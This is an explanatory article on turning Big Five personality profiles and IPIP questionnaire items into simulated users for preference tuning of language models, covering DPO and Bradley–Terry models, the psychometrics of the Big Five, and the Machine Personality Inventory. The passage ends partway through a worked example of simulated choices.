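# Big Five personality traits as a source of preference data and user models for language models

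## Preference data, user models and personality traits

The Big Five are broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, many of which take their statements from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of short self-descriptions. Language model researchers have borrowed both the traits and the statements. To build and test models that suit different people, they need users whose preferences differ in known ways. One easy way to get such users is to invent them by giving each a Big Five profile and deriving from it which responses that user would like.

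How well this works depends on how closely preferences follow personality and on what the researcher wants the invented users for. Assessing either requires some background on how language models learn from preferences.

### Learning from preference pairs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds of work. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning adjusts style and other qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify. Reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. People's tastes influence the model mainly through preference tuning.

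Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which somebody has marked as preferred. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a quick run-through and some rest. Neither reply is wrong, and an annotator picks one. Lambert points out that the chosen reply need not be good, only better than the alternative. Developers collect comparisons rather than ideal answers largely because judging two replies is much easier than writing a good one.

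A training algorithm needs numbers, and the usual bridge from picks to numbers is a reward function: a function that gives each response a number, higher for responses the user likes more. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two. It sets the probability that a user prefers response *a* to response *b* at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

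where *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the warm reply has a reward of 2 and the blunt one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the user picks the warm reply 73 times in 100. A difference of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because only the difference counts. The model treats the other 27 picks as noise: the same person, facing the same pair again, will sometimes choose the other way.

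In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded picks most probable under this formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

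Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, a known formula gives the best language model under the drift penalty: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by *e* to the power *r*/β, and rescale (β sets the strength of the penalty). Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the new model's probability for the response and π_ref the starting model's. A leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains on the pairs directly, minimising

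$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

for each pair, with *y_w* the preferred response and *y_l* the rejected one. Each update widens the gap between the two, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. (In practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further.) According to Lambert, several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simpler and cheaper.

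### What goes wrong when users disagree

The formula above assigns each response a single reward, regardless of who is judging. If half of the users prefer the warm reply by 2 points and the other half prefer the blunt reply by 2 points, the first group picks the warm reply 88 per cent of the time and the second group picks it 12 per cent of the time. The warm reply then wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward difference is zero. The model learns that the two replies are equally good, which is true for none of the users. If 70 per cent of users are in the warm group instead, the warm reply wins about 65 per cent of comparisons and the fitted difference is about 0.63, which is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. Collecting more pairs only makes the estimate of 0.63 more precise.

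With three or more responses, the pooled ranking can put first a response that few people strongly want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally large groups of readers choosing between short, medium and long summaries. The first group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium 1 and short 0. The second gives short 4, medium 1 and long 0. The third gives medium 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 across readers and medium only 1, yet DPO ranks medium first because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in reward grows. When medium is compared with long, the first group chooses long 95 per cent of the time, while the other two each choose medium 73 per cent of the time. The first group's difference in reward is three times as large, but its rate is only 22 points higher, so medium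 wins overall with 50.3 per cent.

That thin margin could be an artefact of the chosen numbers, so Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They grouped respondents by political leaning. The top answer in the ranking that DPO approximates was no group's favourite. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed which one came first.

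Users of language models do seem to disagree in this way. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from anonymous models, and concluded that the site-wide ranking doesn't reflect what most of them prefer. Some of the variation between users' rankings must be noise, since each person casts few votes, but the topics and writing style of a user's queries helped to predict that user's ranking.

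There are two common ways to account for differences in people's preferences. One is to sort people into preference classes, groups assumed to share a reward function, and fit a reward function or a whole language model to each. The other is to give the system a user model, which is whatever it stores about a person to predict their preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of user model. The simplest was a few sentences of demographic facts in the model's instructions. A more detailed one added a summary that another language model had written from the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings. The third was a learned code, a block of numbers that the system places before the prompt and adjusts during training to fit the person's ratings. The system gives new users a generic code.

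A Big Five profile is also a user model, consisting of only five numbers. People can read it, unlike the learned code, but it wasn't developed to predict preferences, as the learned code was.

### Why researchers simulate users

Testing any of this on people is expensive. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small for human preference data. Delivery typically runs over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches.

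Paid data collection also yields less data per person than one might think. PRISM, the 2024 dataset that Kirk and colleagues built on, is unusually rich, with 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. But that is only about 46 ratings per person, from about five conversations each, which is not much for learning someone's tastes across every subject they might raise.

The deeper problem is that nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check whether an algorithm has found it. A person may not even have a fixed one. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the comparison is framed. If a method predicts a person's next choice badly, the method may be at fault, the person may have been inconsistent, or there may have been too little data.

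Simulated users, which are formulas or prompted language models that supply preferences in place of people, avoid most of these difficulties. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it impractical, or even impossible, to obtain throughout the development of a method. Each of their simulated users is a formula that scores a response with a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, using random weights for each user. A researcher can create thousands of such users in an afternoon and knows each user's reward function exactly.

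The other approach is to describe a user in words and ask a language model to play that user. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which describes a user who wants detailed, professional, expert-level answers and tells the model to act as a strict evaluator and choose which of two responses that user would prefer. This is more flexible than a formula, but the correct preferences are less certain because the researcher knows the profile but has to trust the model's interpretation of it.

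That reading may be rather uniform. Zollo and colleagues had a reward model judge responses on behalf of 500 written personas, and a majority of the personas favoured the same response on close to 90 per cent of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted-sum users. Greater disagreement does not by itself make the weighted-sum users more realistic, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users depict human behaviour faithfully. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset on which programs have to tell apart 120 breeds of dog. Hardly anyone needs a program to do that, but methods that got better at it also got better at useful tasks.

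### Traits, types and whose personality

Big Five profiles offer a ready-made way to write such users down. Each trait is a tendency that shows in ordinary behaviour:

- **Openness:** ordering the dish one has never heard of.
- **Conscientiousness:** paying a bill the day it arrives.
- **Extraversion:** striking up conversations with strangers at a party.
- **Agreeableness:** giving up a Saturday to help a neighbour move.
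- **Neuroticism:** lying awake over an awkward remark.

Psychologists identified the Big Five traits by studying which descriptions of people tend to go together, and they score each trait on a continuous scale. Turning these scores into personality types discards information, because types are categories. Suppose a test scores extraversion from 0 to 100 and somebody calls everyone above 50 an extravert. People at 49 and 51 then get different labels although they barely differ, while people at 51 and 95 get the same label.

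Algorithms that sort users into preference classes need categories, so researchers in this area often write about types even when they start from traits. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend types as a standard approximation. Whether people actually cluster into personality types is a separate question, and much disputed.

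The user's personality, which is the subject here, is also easy to confuse with the language model's, because research on both uses the same five traits. Developers train assistants to come across as curious or caring, a practice known as character training. Lambert also describes experiments that shift a model towards either end of each Big Five trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. A user's personality does not logically imply what kind of assistant they want. A very outgoing person may want a terse assistant, and only evidence about people's choices can show whether outgoing people generally do.

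### Three uses of a personality label

Researchers put personality labels to at least three uses, and evidence that supports one can be worthless for another.

The least demanding use of Big Five traits is as a test case for algorithms. Chidambaram and colleagues defined three artificial personalities as lists of five numbers, two of them exact opposites. To test whether their method could uncover hidden groups from choices alone, they simulated users with these personalities choosing between statements from the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), a set of IPIP-derived items first made to test language models. The simulated preferences don't have to match those of real people for this purpose. The groups need to differ in ways the researcher knows, and they should be about as hard to uncover as real ones.

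A researcher who uses a personality label as a stand-in for real people assumes that someone with that profile would choose roughly as the simulated user does. Success at sorting artificial users is not evidence for this assumption. Testing it requires giving the same choices to people with known trait scores and counting how often their answers match the simulated user's. Because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice, the fair standard for the match rate is how well a person's earlier answers predict their own later ones.

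A company that stores a personality profile to personalise a product needs the profile to improve the responses a particular person gets, compared with what the company could do without it. A trait might shift the average taste of a large group, which is enough to make a simulated population more lifelike, but still be of little help in guessing what one member of the group wants today. The profile also has to compete with asking users what they like or learning from their past choices. The participants whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed were more favourable to methods that ask for preferences outright than to methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. A questionnaire that users knowingly fill in is a milder form of inference than a profile guessed from old conversations, but it takes more of their time than a direct question about preferred length or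 tone.

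## How the Big Five and the IPIP items were built and what they measure

Psychologists found the Big Five by starting from the words in dictionaries. In 1884 the English scientist Francis Galton consulted a dictionary to estimate how many words describe character. He was acting on what psychologists now call the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with each other come to be expressed as single words. If so, a researcher can list the important traits by starting from the vocabulary, without first needing a theory of the mind.

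John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, recount how Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms from an unabridged English dictionary in 1936, too many to work with. The list included passing moods (*elated*) and judgements (*worthy*) as well as lasting traits (*sociable*). Raymond Cattell reduced about 4,500 of the trait terms to 35 variables, largely because analysing a bigger set was too laborious at the time. He believed that the 35 variables reflected a dozen or more dimensions, but others who reanalysed the data could reproduce only five. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found the same five in eight samples.

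These findings all rested on one man's choice of 35 variables, so the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, which he scored in 75 groups of related meaning. He found the same five dimensions, and they barely changed when he allowed for more than five. Peer ratings on a shorter list of common adjectives gave nearly the same result as self-ratings. Warren Norman, who had compiled the word list behind this work, had expected a fuller vocabulary to reveal more dimensions. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), Goldberg calls this an appealing conjecture that proved wrong.

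### How factor analysis produces five traits

The method behind these results, factor analysis, starts from a table of correlations. Many people rate themselves on each adjective, and the analyst computes how closely each pair of ratings goes together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Suppose *talkative* and *outgoing* correlate at 0.56, *talkative* and *lively* at 0.48, and *outgoing* and *lively* at 0.42. One unobserved quantity, a factor, could account for all three figures. Factor analysis models a person's rating on item *i* as a weighted sum of a few factors plus a remainder specific to that item:

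$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{im} f_m + e_i$$

The weights λ are the loadings. With standardised ratings and uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. In the example, a single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 fits exactly, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The square of a loading is the share of an item's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 64 per cent for *talkative* and 36 per cent for *lively*. If people also rate themselves on *tidy*, *punctual* and *careful*, and these correlate with one another but hardly at all with the first three, the analyst needs a second factor.

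The analyst names each factor by looking at the items with high loadings, and might decide that the first is extraversion. The analyst also has to choose how many factors to keep, because each extra one reproduces the correlations a little better. Analysts usually keep a factor if it is large enough to matter and turns up again in new data. John Digman had long argued for about ten factors, but changed his mind because the larger sets didn't replicate. While preparing correlation tables from classic studies for a class in 1978, he found that the studies agreed strikingly when he extracted five factors but contradicted one another when he extracted six or more.

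The analyst must also choose where to put the axes, because with two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. An item that loads 0.8 on one factor and 0 on another will load 0.57 on both if the analyst turns the axes by 45 degrees. By convention, analysts prefer the position in which most items load highly on one factor and close to zero on the rest. Goldberg compares this to early mapmakers' choice of north–south and east–west lines, when other grids would have located every city just as precisely.

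Peabody and Goldberg (1989) call the choice of which trait words to include by far the most important influence on any factor structure. For example, Dutch researchers excluded words for intellect and talent, and their fifth factor was mostly about unconventionality and rebellion, while German researchers included such words and found an intellect factor. Two Italian teams began with the same vocabulary but found different factors. Five is therefore the number of factors that tends to recur when researchers sample trait words broadly and look for broad dimensions. Goldberg insists, as do John and colleagues, that it was never meant as a claim that people differ in only five ways.

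Questionnaire writers also settled on five traits, partly because of the dictionary research. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae first regrouped the scales of Cattell's questionnaire into neuroticism, extraversion and openness, the N, E and O of their NEO inventory. In 1983 they invited Goldberg to Baltimore, where he argued that they needed two more dimensions, and they added agreeableness and conscientiousness. Their revised inventory of 1992, the NEO PI-R, has 240 items and divides each trait into six narrower facets. It differs from the dictionary-based version in two ways. Costa and McCrae put warmth under extraversion, while the dictionary studies put it under agreeableness, and they define the fifth trait as openness to experience, which is broader than intellect or imagination.

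### A public-domain item pool

The NEO PI-R is a commercial product. Copyright prevents researchers from copying its items into a new format or posting them on a website, and students often lack the money or the professional qualifications to buy it. Goldberg wanted items that anybody could use and improve.

The first IPIP items came from the Netherlands. According to the International Personality Item Pool's history of the project, Wim Hofstee and colleagues at the University of Groningen wrote 1,311 short phrases about behaviour, because they thought people interpret concrete phrases more uniformly than abstract adjectives. They kept the 914 that translated well into both English and German. In 1994 Goldberg and Gerard Saucier gave 858 of the English items, reworded into the first person ("Act wild and crazy"), to about 850 homeowners in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon. The same volunteers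 later completed many commercial inventories by post, so Goldberg could look for free items whose answers correlated with scores on each commercial scale.

Goldberg presented the International Personality Item Pool at a conference in 1996, where commercial test authors worried aloud about copyright and about job applicants using the free scoring keys to cheat. The website followed in 1998, and Goldberg oversaw it until his death in March 2026. The site now holds more than 3,000 items and 250 scales, which anyone may copy, edit or translate without permission or payment. Those terms suit language model researchers, who need to reprint items in prompts and datasets, as the makers of the MPI did.

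Goldberg built the 300-item IPIP-NEO as a free counterpart to the NEO PI-R. For each of the 30 facets, he correlated all 1,252 items then in the pool with volunteers' scores on the commercial scale, and took the five items with the strongest positive correlations and the five with the strongest negative ones. He then replaced near-duplicates, items that didn't fit the facet's theme and items that made the scale less consistent. John Johnson later cut the ten items per facet to four, as he describes in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014). He repeatedly dropped the item that correlated least with the rest of its scale, then made some substitutions by hand. He removed an item about belief in one true religion because it could cause legal trouble in hiring. The resulting IPIP-NEO-120 has 24 items for each trait.

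| Trait | Facets | Agreeing raises the score | Agreeing lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect, liberalism | Have a vivid imagination | Dislike changes |
| Conscientiousness | self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline, cautiousness | Like to tidy up | Waste my time |
| Extraversion | friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness | Love large parties | Avoid crowds |
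| Agreeableness | trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty, sympathy | Love to help others | Insult people |
| Neuroticism | anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation, vulnerability | Worry about things | Remain calm under pressure |

### Scoring a questionnaire

The last two columns of the table illustrate keying, the sign that indicates whether agreement raises or lowers the trait score. People rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The scorer keeps the rating unchanged for a positively keyed item and subtracts it from 6 for a negatively keyed one, so that 5 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 4.

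Four items measure the assertiveness facet of extraversion. Tom gives a 5 to each of "Take charge", "Try to lead others" and "Take control of things". He gives a 2 to "Wait for others to lead the way", which is negatively keyed and so counts as 4. His assertiveness score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19 out of 20. Adding the scores for all six facets gives an extraversion score between 24 and 120.

Maya has the same extraversion score as Tom:

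| Facet of extraversion | Tom | Maya |
|---|---:|---:|
| Friendliness | 9 | 17 |
| Gregariousness | 7 | 18 |
| Assertiveness | 19 | 8 |
| Activity level | 18 | 9 |
| Excitement-seeking | 14 | 10 |
| Cheerfulness | 11 | 16 |
| **Extraversion** | **78** | **78** |

Tom runs meetings and goes home early, while Maya loves a crowd and is happy to let somebody else choose the restaurant. Both have a trait score of 78, so a system that stores only that score can't distinguish them. More than two quadrillion possible sets of answers add up to 78, though most are combinations that hardly anyone would give.

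The difference between Tom and Maya is more than random error. *A Comprehensive Multivariate Generalizability Theory-Based Analysis of Responses to the IPIP-NEO-120* (Vispoel, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 447,500 people and found that 28 of the 30 facet scores added information beyond the score for the trait they belong to. The trait scores were generally more accurate, as one would expect with six times as many items.

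### How good the measurements are

Reliability is the degree to which a score is free of random error. Psychologists most often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how closely they agree. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄* it is, in its standardised form,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

In a sample of 619,150 people who took the 120-item form online, Johnson found alphas of 0.90 for neuroticism and conscientiousness, 0.89 for extraversion, 0.86 for agreeableness and 0.81 for openness. Alphas for the facets ranged from 0.63 to 0.88. The trait alphas are high largely because each trait scale has 24 items. By the formula for alpha, 24 items reach 0.89 with an average correlation of only about 0.25, so the extraversion items can differ a good deal from one another.

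Even with a reliability of 0.90, one person's score leaves considerable uncertainty. The typical error is √(1 − 0.90), or about 0.32, of the standard deviation of scores. Someone who scores exactly at the average could plausibly belong anywhere from about the 27th to the 73rd percentile. With a reliability of 0.75, the average for the four-item facets in Johnson's online data, the range widens to roughly the 16th to the 84th. Johnson considers the facet scales good enough for research but probably not for important decisions about individuals. Choosing the tone of a chatbot's reply is also a decision about an individual, though a less important one than hiring.

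Alpha comes from a single sitting, so it can't show whether people would get the same score next month. That is retest stability, the correlation between two administrations of the same questionnaire. Johnson reports none for the IPIP-NEO-120, and the nearest evidence comes from other inventories:

- For the NEO PI-R, *The Big Five Personality Traits and Brain Arousal in the Resting State* cites one-month correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 for traits and 0.48 to 0.90 for facets, from the German manual.
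- Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, pooled 848 stability coefficients from many Big Five measures and got lower averages, from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion.
- Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, retested people after 13 days on a questionnaire with six traits instead of five. The median correlation was 0.88 for traits, 0.81 for facets and 0.65 for single items.

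The drop to 0.65 matters to anyone who builds a simulated user from single answers. Within two weeks, people's answers to one statement shift quite a lot relative to other people's, even though their trait scores hardly change.

Validity is the separate matter of whether a score measures what it is named for. One way to check it is to compare the IPIP-NEO with the NEO PI-R, the test it imitates. The four-item IPIP-NEO facet scales correlate with their NEO PI-R counterparts at 0.66 on average, and the ten-item versions at 0.73. Random error in both tests lowers these correlations. After a standard correction for that error, they rise to 0.91 and 0.94, so the free IPIP-NEO scales and the commercial NEO PI-R scales measure nearly the same things.

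As a harder check, Johnson compared volunteers' scores on the short form with ratings from acquaintances. The correlations for the five traits averaged 0.46 on one rating questionnaire and 0.40 on another. In a separate sample of 160 people, the average was 0.37. Psychologists regard this as ordinary agreement between two imperfect observers, but a correlation of 0.46 means that the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation. It is also unclear which traits acquaintances judge best, because openness had the closest match in the first sample (0.57 on the first questionnaire) and one of the poorest in the second (0.27).

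How well a personality scale predicts an outcome depends heavily on the outcome. Johnson cites a 1972 study in which Goldberg compared different ways to build scales from one set of items and found that the method made little difference overall. Scales built by the methods that Johnson used for his short form correlated about 0.40 with the most predictable outcomes and about 0.10 with the least predictable. Other people's ratings of a person's sociability were much easier to predict than the subject the person chose to study.

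The assignment of facets to traits is also partly a convention, because the data fit the standard five traits well but would also fit a somewhat different five. When Johnson analysed the 619,150 responses with a close relative of factor analysis, self-consciousness, officially a facet of neuroticism, loaded −0.73 on extraversion and 0.00 on neuroticism. The neuroticism factor had anger at one end and cooperation and cautiousness at the other. When he rotated the axes towards the published NEO PI-R solution, all five factors matched it closely, with similarity coefficients between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

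### Who the respondents are

Johnson put the questionnaires on a website that gave visitors a written description of their personality in return for their answers. He has since released the answers, which are among the largest open sources of item-level personality data. The files that Kajonius and Johnson (2019) posted as *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* contain answers from 307,313 people who took the 300-item form, 619,150 who took the 120-item form and an earlier set of 20,993, along with the scoring key. Before release, Johnson removed duplicates and people who had skipped too many questions or appeared not to be reading them, about 8 per cent of the 300-item group and 10 per cent of the 120-item group.

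These people selected themselves, either finding the site on their own or hearing of it from someone. Their average age is 25, about 60 per cent are women, and more than half of those who took the shorter form live in the United States. People curious enough about their own personality to answer 120 or 300 questions must be heavily over-represented. This may do limited harm to studies of how answers correlate. It is a bigger problem for researchers who draw profiles from the files to simulate a population, because the result will resemble visitors to a personality website in the 2000s and early 2010s, and an "average" score will mean average among those visitors.

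### Objections and replies

Questionnaires record what people say about themselves, and people may flatter themselves or not know themselves well. The main response to this concern is that self-ratings agree with ratings by acquaintances, who have less reason to hold the same mistaken beliefs about a person. In both of Johnson's samples, this agreement was weakest for agreeableness, a trait on which people are probably strongly tempted to look good.

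A subtler bias is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items would cancel it, but Johnson prioritized consistency over balance. On the short form, 17 of the 24 neuroticism items are positively keyed, compared with only 7 of the 24 agreeableness items. A person who rates every statement half a point too high gains five points of neuroticism and loses five of agreeableness. To test whether this matters, Johnson estimated each volunteer's tendency to agree from 29 pairs of opposite statements, such as "Trust others" and "Distrust people". He subtracted this estimate from every answer and divided the result by the spread of the person's answers. The scores' average correlation with acquaintances' ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.08, and he concluded that acquiescence was not a problem.

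That collapse looks too large to be informative. The openness scale has 12 positively keyed and 12 negatively keyed items, so subtracting a constant from every answer leaves its total unchanged, and the totals on the other scales should shift only modestly. The adjustment itself, perhaps the division by each person's spread, probably damaged the scores. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, was only weakly related to personality, with correlations of about −0.15 with conscientiousness, which is better evidence that it does little harm.

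Evidence for the five factors is also weaker outside the West. *Personality traits across countries* (2017) cites a study of illiterate indigenous farmers in the Amazon that could establish only two dimensions, resembling agreeableness and conscientiousness. According to *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* (2022), Big Five questionnaires work less well outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, especially in face-to-face interviews. IPIP forms have the same weakness. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review, lists average alphas of 0.61 in Ukraine and 0.56 in Malaysia for a 20-item version. In *Big five and higher-order personality traits matter for climate-risk perception* (2026), a study of Moroccan farmers, another 20-item version fitted the five-factor model poorly, with 0.84 on one index of fit (researchers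 usually want at least 0.90) and 0.12 on an index of misfit (they usually want 0.08 or less).

Some of this is due to the instruments. A shorter scale has a lower alpha even when its items agree equally well. With four items per trait, the Malaysian figure implies an average correlation of 0.24 between items, almost the same as for Johnson's 24 extraversion items, which reach an alpha of 0.89. The 50-item IPIP form did reproduce the five factors in Mandarin and Croatian. Translation also distorts meaning. John and colleagues describe how the German word *temperamentvoll*, meaning full of life, became "temperamental" in English. When bilinguals rated themselves in English and German two weeks apart, their answers correlated at only 0.52 on average, and near zero for a few words.

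These points do not justify comparing average scores between countries. Such comparisons require the same answer to indicate the same level of the trait everywhere, and a test of a short Big Five questionnaire in 19 countries did not fully confirm that it does. The meaning of some items clearly varies by country. For example, agreeing with "Tend to vote for liberal political candidates" raises the openness score on the IPIP-NEO-120, but *liberal* means different things in the United States and Australia.

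Some researchers argue for six factors instead of five. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, notes that early Dutch, English and German studies supported the Big Five, whereas studies of Hungarian, Italian and French pointed to six factors. The best-known six-factor model, HEXACO, adds honesty-humility, which contrasts sincere and modest people with sly and boastful ones. John and colleagues replied in 2008 that such models keep the Big Five and add to them, and that the additions rarely recur when independent teams look for them. The claim that they rarely recur is hard to reconcile with the six-factor results in three languages. Saucier and Goldberg (2001) also proposed testing structures with only one, two or three very broad factors, and these often recur across languages more reliably than the Big Five do.

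The practical loss is limited for IPIP-NEO users, because the morality and modesty facets measure much of honesty-humility with items like "Cheat to get ahead" and "Boast about my virtues". Researchers lose that information if they keep only the agreeableness total, since a modest person with a quick temper can score the same as a patient person who boasts.

The deepest objection is that the traits may not explain behavior. Saying that Maya goes to parties because she is extraverted explains little if the evidence for her extraversion is that she goes to parties. Costa and McCrae answer that the traits reflect real "basic tendencies" in each person, which can't be observed directly but can be inferred by adding up many items. *If Gordon Allport was right* (2025) follows Allport in taking the opposite view, that the factors are abstractions from differences across a population and describe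 an average person who doesn't exist. Goldberg takes a more modest position, calling the traits phenotypic, meaning that they classify outward differences and leave the causes open.

A user model can be useful without explaining the causes of behaviour, as long as it predicts behaviour. Doctors likewise used many drugs before anyone knew how they worked. But a description without a mechanism supports predictions only about the kinds of behaviour that researchers have checked it against.

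### What the items ask

Respondents are usually told to describe themselves as they generally are, as in *Why take the risk?*, a study of people who drive through floodwater. Nearly all of the 120 statements concern habits, feelings and beliefs, such as how often a person panics, leaves a mess or takes charge. A handful concern taste, and the only two that mention anything to read, "Love to read challenging material" and "Do not like poetry", both belong to openness. None concerns the length, tone or layout of a text, and respondents are never given two versions of a text to choose between.

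## Turning personality vectors into classes of simulated users

People rate one statement at a time in personality questionnaires, but preference training requires choices between texts. The simplest way to produce those choices is to use the statements as the texts. A program takes two statements and uses a simulated user's Big Five profile to work out which one that user would pick. This requires a large set of statements with machine-readable trait labels. Such a set already existed, though its makers built it for another purpose.

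### The Machine Personality Inventory

*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) to test whether language models answer personality questions as consistently as people do. Its items come from the IPIP-NEO questionnaires, which draw on the IPIP, and from the BFI-S, a 15-item Big Five questionnaire. The MPI has a 120-item version and a version with about 1,000 items.

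Each item is a short phrase that completes a sentence addressed to the model, such as "You love to help others". The model answers on the same five-point scale that people use. Each item is also labeled with a trait and a plus or minus sign, and the sign is called the item's keying. "Love to help others" has a plus on agreeableness, "Often make last-minute plans" has a minus on conscientiousness, and "Have difficulty imagining things" has a minus on openness.

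Jiang and colleagues gave the 120 items to six models and compared the results with Johnson's 619,150 human respondents. They treated a small spread of answers within a trait as a sign of a stable personality. A model that calls every statement "very accurate" gets a mixture of fives and ones on each trait, and therefore a large spread. The standard deviation was about 1.0 on every trait for both people and Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 as having human-level consistency, but its standard deviations ranged from 1.2 to 1.8. On average, these were slightly larger than those of GPT-Neo, one of the models they describe as lacking a stable personality.

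Although none of this was about users, the part of the MPI that proved useful for simulating them was its list of phrases and labels. The labels describe what agreeing with a phrase reveals about a person, which can be quite different from what that person would like to read. For example, "Know the answers to many questions" has a minus on agreeableness, presumably because modesty is one of that trait's facets, but an agreeable person may still want an assistant that knows the answers to many questions.

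### Three vectors and one formula

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues use 990 MPI phrases as the options between which simulated users choose. Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of the five traits and counts as 0 on the other four. The users come in three preference classes, each defined by a vector of five numbers:

| Class | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Share of users |
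|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 | 30% |
| P2 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 | 30% |
| P3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

P1 users favour phrases that describe an imaginative, outgoing and calm person. P2 users are their exact opposites, a design chosen because it makes the two classes hard to tell apart in pooled data. P3 users respond only to phrases about being organised or kind.

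The reward that a user in class *k* gets from a phrase *x* is the inner product of the class vector *v* and the phrase's scores *s*. To compute it, one multiplies the two numbers for each trait and adds up the five results:

$$r_k(x) = v_k \cdot s(x) = \sum_{t \in \{O,C,E,A,N\}} v_{k,t}\, s_t(x)$$

Each phrase scores on only one trait, so four of the five products are zero. The reward is the class's number for that trait, with its sign reversed if the phrase scores −1. For example, a phrase that scores +1 on openness has a reward of 3 for a P1 user, −3 for a P2 user and 0 for a P3 user.

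To create one data point, the program draws a class at random, weighted by the classes' shares. It then draws two or three phrases, adds an instruction to pick the one that best matches the user's own personality (worded in one of 50 ways) and simulates a choice with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each simulated user makes only one comparison. Because the instruction asks users to describe themselves, the recorded preference is really a questionnaire answer in the form of a choice.

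Suppose the program draws "Act wild and crazy", which scores +1 on extraversion, and "Love to help others", which scores +1 on agreeableness:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward for "Act wild and crazy" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Reward for "Love to help others" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Probability of choosing "Act wild and crazy" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

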